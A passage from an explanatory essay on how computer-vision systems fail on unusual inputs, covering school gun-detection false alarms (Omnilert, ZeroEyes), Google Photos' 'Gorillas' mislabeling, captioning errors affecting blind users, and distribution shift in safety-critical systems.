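On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches the school district's camera footage for guns, flagged him. According to the students' legal complaint, recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and three friends, and searched them without finding a weapon.

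People reviewed the alert at several points before that. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it made it resemble a gun, and that it still looks like one to most people. Allen, who also saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing privacy, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

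The next reviewers judged the alert correctly. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that Omnilert's alert arrived at 7:04 p.m. and that two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

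The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, and did not notice the cancellation until later. According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that viewing alerts this way on a phone could cause a user to miss a cancellation. In Charles County, another Maryland school district with the same software, alerts go only to the security team.

The inspector general also found that the alert came from the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, and not from the chip bag alone. This is a bit like the toothbrush in the baby's fist, where most of the evidence about the object was hidden or very small. Students often hold snacks at school, but pictures of this may be rare in Omnilert's training data. The data is not public, so this is a guess.

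Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part in both the alert and the response. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and does not use race. That reasoning describes how the software is meant to work. Comparing false alarms among students of different races would test for bias more directly, but the published findings don't include such a comparison.

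### What the alert figures mean

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's figures for Baltimore County. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required police. So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would require police.

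The students' lawyers cite these findings to support their claim that over 99% of alerts were false. That claim is slightly overstated, because some of the alerts involved replica guns or other objects worth checking. But the figures do cast doubt on the software's confidence scores. According to the lawsuit, the software gave Allen's picture a 90% probability of containing a gun. If that is a typical score for an alert that reaches a school, the scores are badly calibrated.

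Guns are so rare that even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 7,000 cameras each supply one picture per second for eight hours a day, which makes about 200 million pictures daily. A detector that wrongly flags only one picture in 10 million would still raise 20 false alarms a day. If a real gun appears once a year, nearly every alert will be false.

The alert figures also don't show how many guns the software misses. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon, according to CNN. This is a different problem from mislabeling a visible object. A student injured in the shooting has sued the company, arguing that it did not adequately disclose limits such as distance.

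### A clarinet held like a rifle

On December 9, 2025, software from ZeroEyes flagged a picture of a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Police went to the school, and it went into lockdown. According to a police report that WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) describes, the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a Christmas-themed dress-up day and held his clarinet like a shouldered rifle.

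Trained ZeroEyes employees, many with military or police experience, check each alert before it goes out, and they approved this one. A closer look at the footage then suggested that the object was a musical instrument, and an officer found the student with his clarinet in the band room.

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." The district's superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended. Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but maintained that its system had responded as designed, the Baltimore Sun (2025) reported.

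This defense makes sense if missing a gun is far worse than raising a false alarm. The less harm a false alarm does by comparison, the less certain the company needs to be before sending an alert. If a missed gun is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should send any alert with more than a 1% chance of being right. Most alerts could then be wrong even if the system was working as intended.

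The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. It is small if a security officer glances at a picture, and large if armed police run toward teenagers, one of whom might reach into a pocket at the wrong moment. School safety specialist Amanda Klinger warned in the Post of "alarm fatigue", in which people take alerts less seriously after many false ones. They might then fail to respond when an alert correctly identifies a gun.

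Human review helps less when reviewers are prone to the same mistakes as the software. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a person who receives an urgent computer alert about a gun will tend to agree with it. This fits the clarinet case, where the costume and pose probably influenced the reviewers as much as the instrument did. At Kenwood, the officials who took a minute or two caught the mistake.

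ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Without the number of false alarms and missed guns over the same period, that figure can't show how accurate the system is.

### An ordinary photograph of two people

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had sorted pictures of him and a friend into an album labeled "Gorillas". The pictures were ordinary snapshots, but the training data may have included too few photographs of dark-skinned people. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Google never published a full account of the cause.

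Later research showed that such gaps can be large. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An average over mostly light-skinned faces would have hidden most of that difference.

The label did harm because racists have long compared Black people to apes. A classifier's usual training loss doesn't account for what a label means to people. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 2%, the loss is the same whether its top guess is an insult or a harmless mistake. A developer who wants to avoid some errors more than others has to build that preference into the training or into how the program uses the labels.

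Google apologized and removed the label. When Wired tested the app in 2018, searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing, even in a collection with many pictures of these animals. The New York Times found in 2023 that Google's app still couldn't find gorillas, and that Apple's couldn't either. Removing the label prevents the insult from recurring in that form, but it also means that real gorillas are never labeled. It doesn't show whether the underlying network has improved.

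### Captions for people who can't see the picture

If a toothbrush is captioned as a baseball bat, a sighted person can see the error, but a blind person who relies on the caption can check it only against the surrounding text and general knowledge.

For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six blind or visually impaired people reading tweets with automatic captions, some of which did not fit the tweet. The participants trusted the captions a lot. When a caption and a tweet seemed to conflict, they often made up details to reconcile the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong.

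This makes errors on unusual pictures particularly hard to catch. People do post strange photographs, so a reader can't dismiss every odd caption and may reasonably invent a story to explain one. A routine caption for a strange picture, like the one about the "parked" airliner, gives even less reason for doubt.

In a second experiment, with 100 blind or visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues varied how captions expressed uncertainty. Wording that emphasized the chance of error made people more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch than wording that emphasized the chance of being correct. "I'm 30% likely to be wrong" raises more suspicion than "I'm 70% likely to be right," though the two mean the same thing. Either wording helps only if the number is roughly accurate.

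In *ROME*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested captions in products that people used. They digitally removed an object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background and had the captioner describe both versions. Removing an object should never add a new one to the caption. When they removed a vase from a group in a stone window, for example, one captioner changed "vases" to "balls", so at least one of the two captions had to be wrong.

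Raters found the edited pictures nearly as natural as the original photographs. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant entirely natural, the edited pictures averaged 3.33 and the originals 3.56.

Yu and colleagues then took 100 pictures that had caused errors in five other captioning systems and tried them on Facebook and PowerPoint:

| Error | Facebook | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Left out an object | 37 | 29 |
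| Wrong number of objects | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong object | 2 | 13 |
| Wrong action | 1 | 1 |
| No caption | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 46 |

Another system had already misread each of these pictures, so the error rates don't reflect everyday use. The types of error are more informative. Facebook's captions often left out an object but rarely named the wrong one, while PowerPoint's misidentified objects more often, including calling a sheep a dog. An omission can mislead a blind reader less than a false statement, but the reader can't notice it from the caption alone.

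VLMs now give much fuller descriptions and can answer questions about them. In a two-week diary study from 2025, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people use a VLM-based app. In a preliminary analysis of 60 entries from six of them, participants rated the descriptions an average of 3.75 out of 5 for trust and 4.15 for satisfaction. Some relied on the app for serious matters such as the dosage of a medicine. The sample is too small to measure how often such trust is misplaced, but a plausible, invented dose could do real damage. VLMs also sometimes describe pictures they never received, so even a failed upload might produce a confident answer.

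### Failures without warning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats these failures as one instance of a general safety problem. A system in use will eventually receive inputs that differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. It may then perform badly while its confidence remains high. The paper gives the example of a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for a person to check.

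Good average accuracy is little protection against errors on unusual pictures. Suppose a classifier labels a million pictures, of which 999,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are unusual. If it gets 0.1% of the ordinary ones and half of the unusual ones wrong, it makes 1,499 errors, for an accuracy of 99.85%. Suppose also that a human reviewer checks its low-confidence answers, and that this catches 90% of the errors on ordinary pictures but only 10% of those on unusual ones. About 100 ordinary errors and 450 unusual ones get through, so the unusual pictures, which are 0.1% of the total, account for about four fifths of the errors that nobody catches.

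Amodei and colleagues suggest several research directions, including systems that recognize unfamiliar inputs and then act conservatively or ask a person. But at 45 mph, there is little time to ask. The Tempe car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the crash, and she had been watching her phone. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a long run of uneventful trips probably makes it harder for an operator to stay alert.

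However, people also fail on unusual inputs, so the fair comparison is between a system and whatever it replaces. A blind person's alternative to an imperfect caption is often no caption, or a wait for sighted help. A tired guard watching dozens of screens will also miss guns. In Tempe, the same comparison counts against Uber's system, which was worse than the attentive driver and working factory braking system it replaced.

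Driverless robotaxis now compare much better with human drivers. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The figure comes from the company, but it includes any strange scenes the cars met, as often as they occurred. That makes it far better evidence of safety than accuracy on a test set of ordinary photographs.

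It still applies only to the roads and conditions of those miles, and a city with heavy snow would be a new distribution shift. Errors in a fleet are also less independent than errors among human drivers, because a thousand cars with the same software could all misread the same overturned bus.
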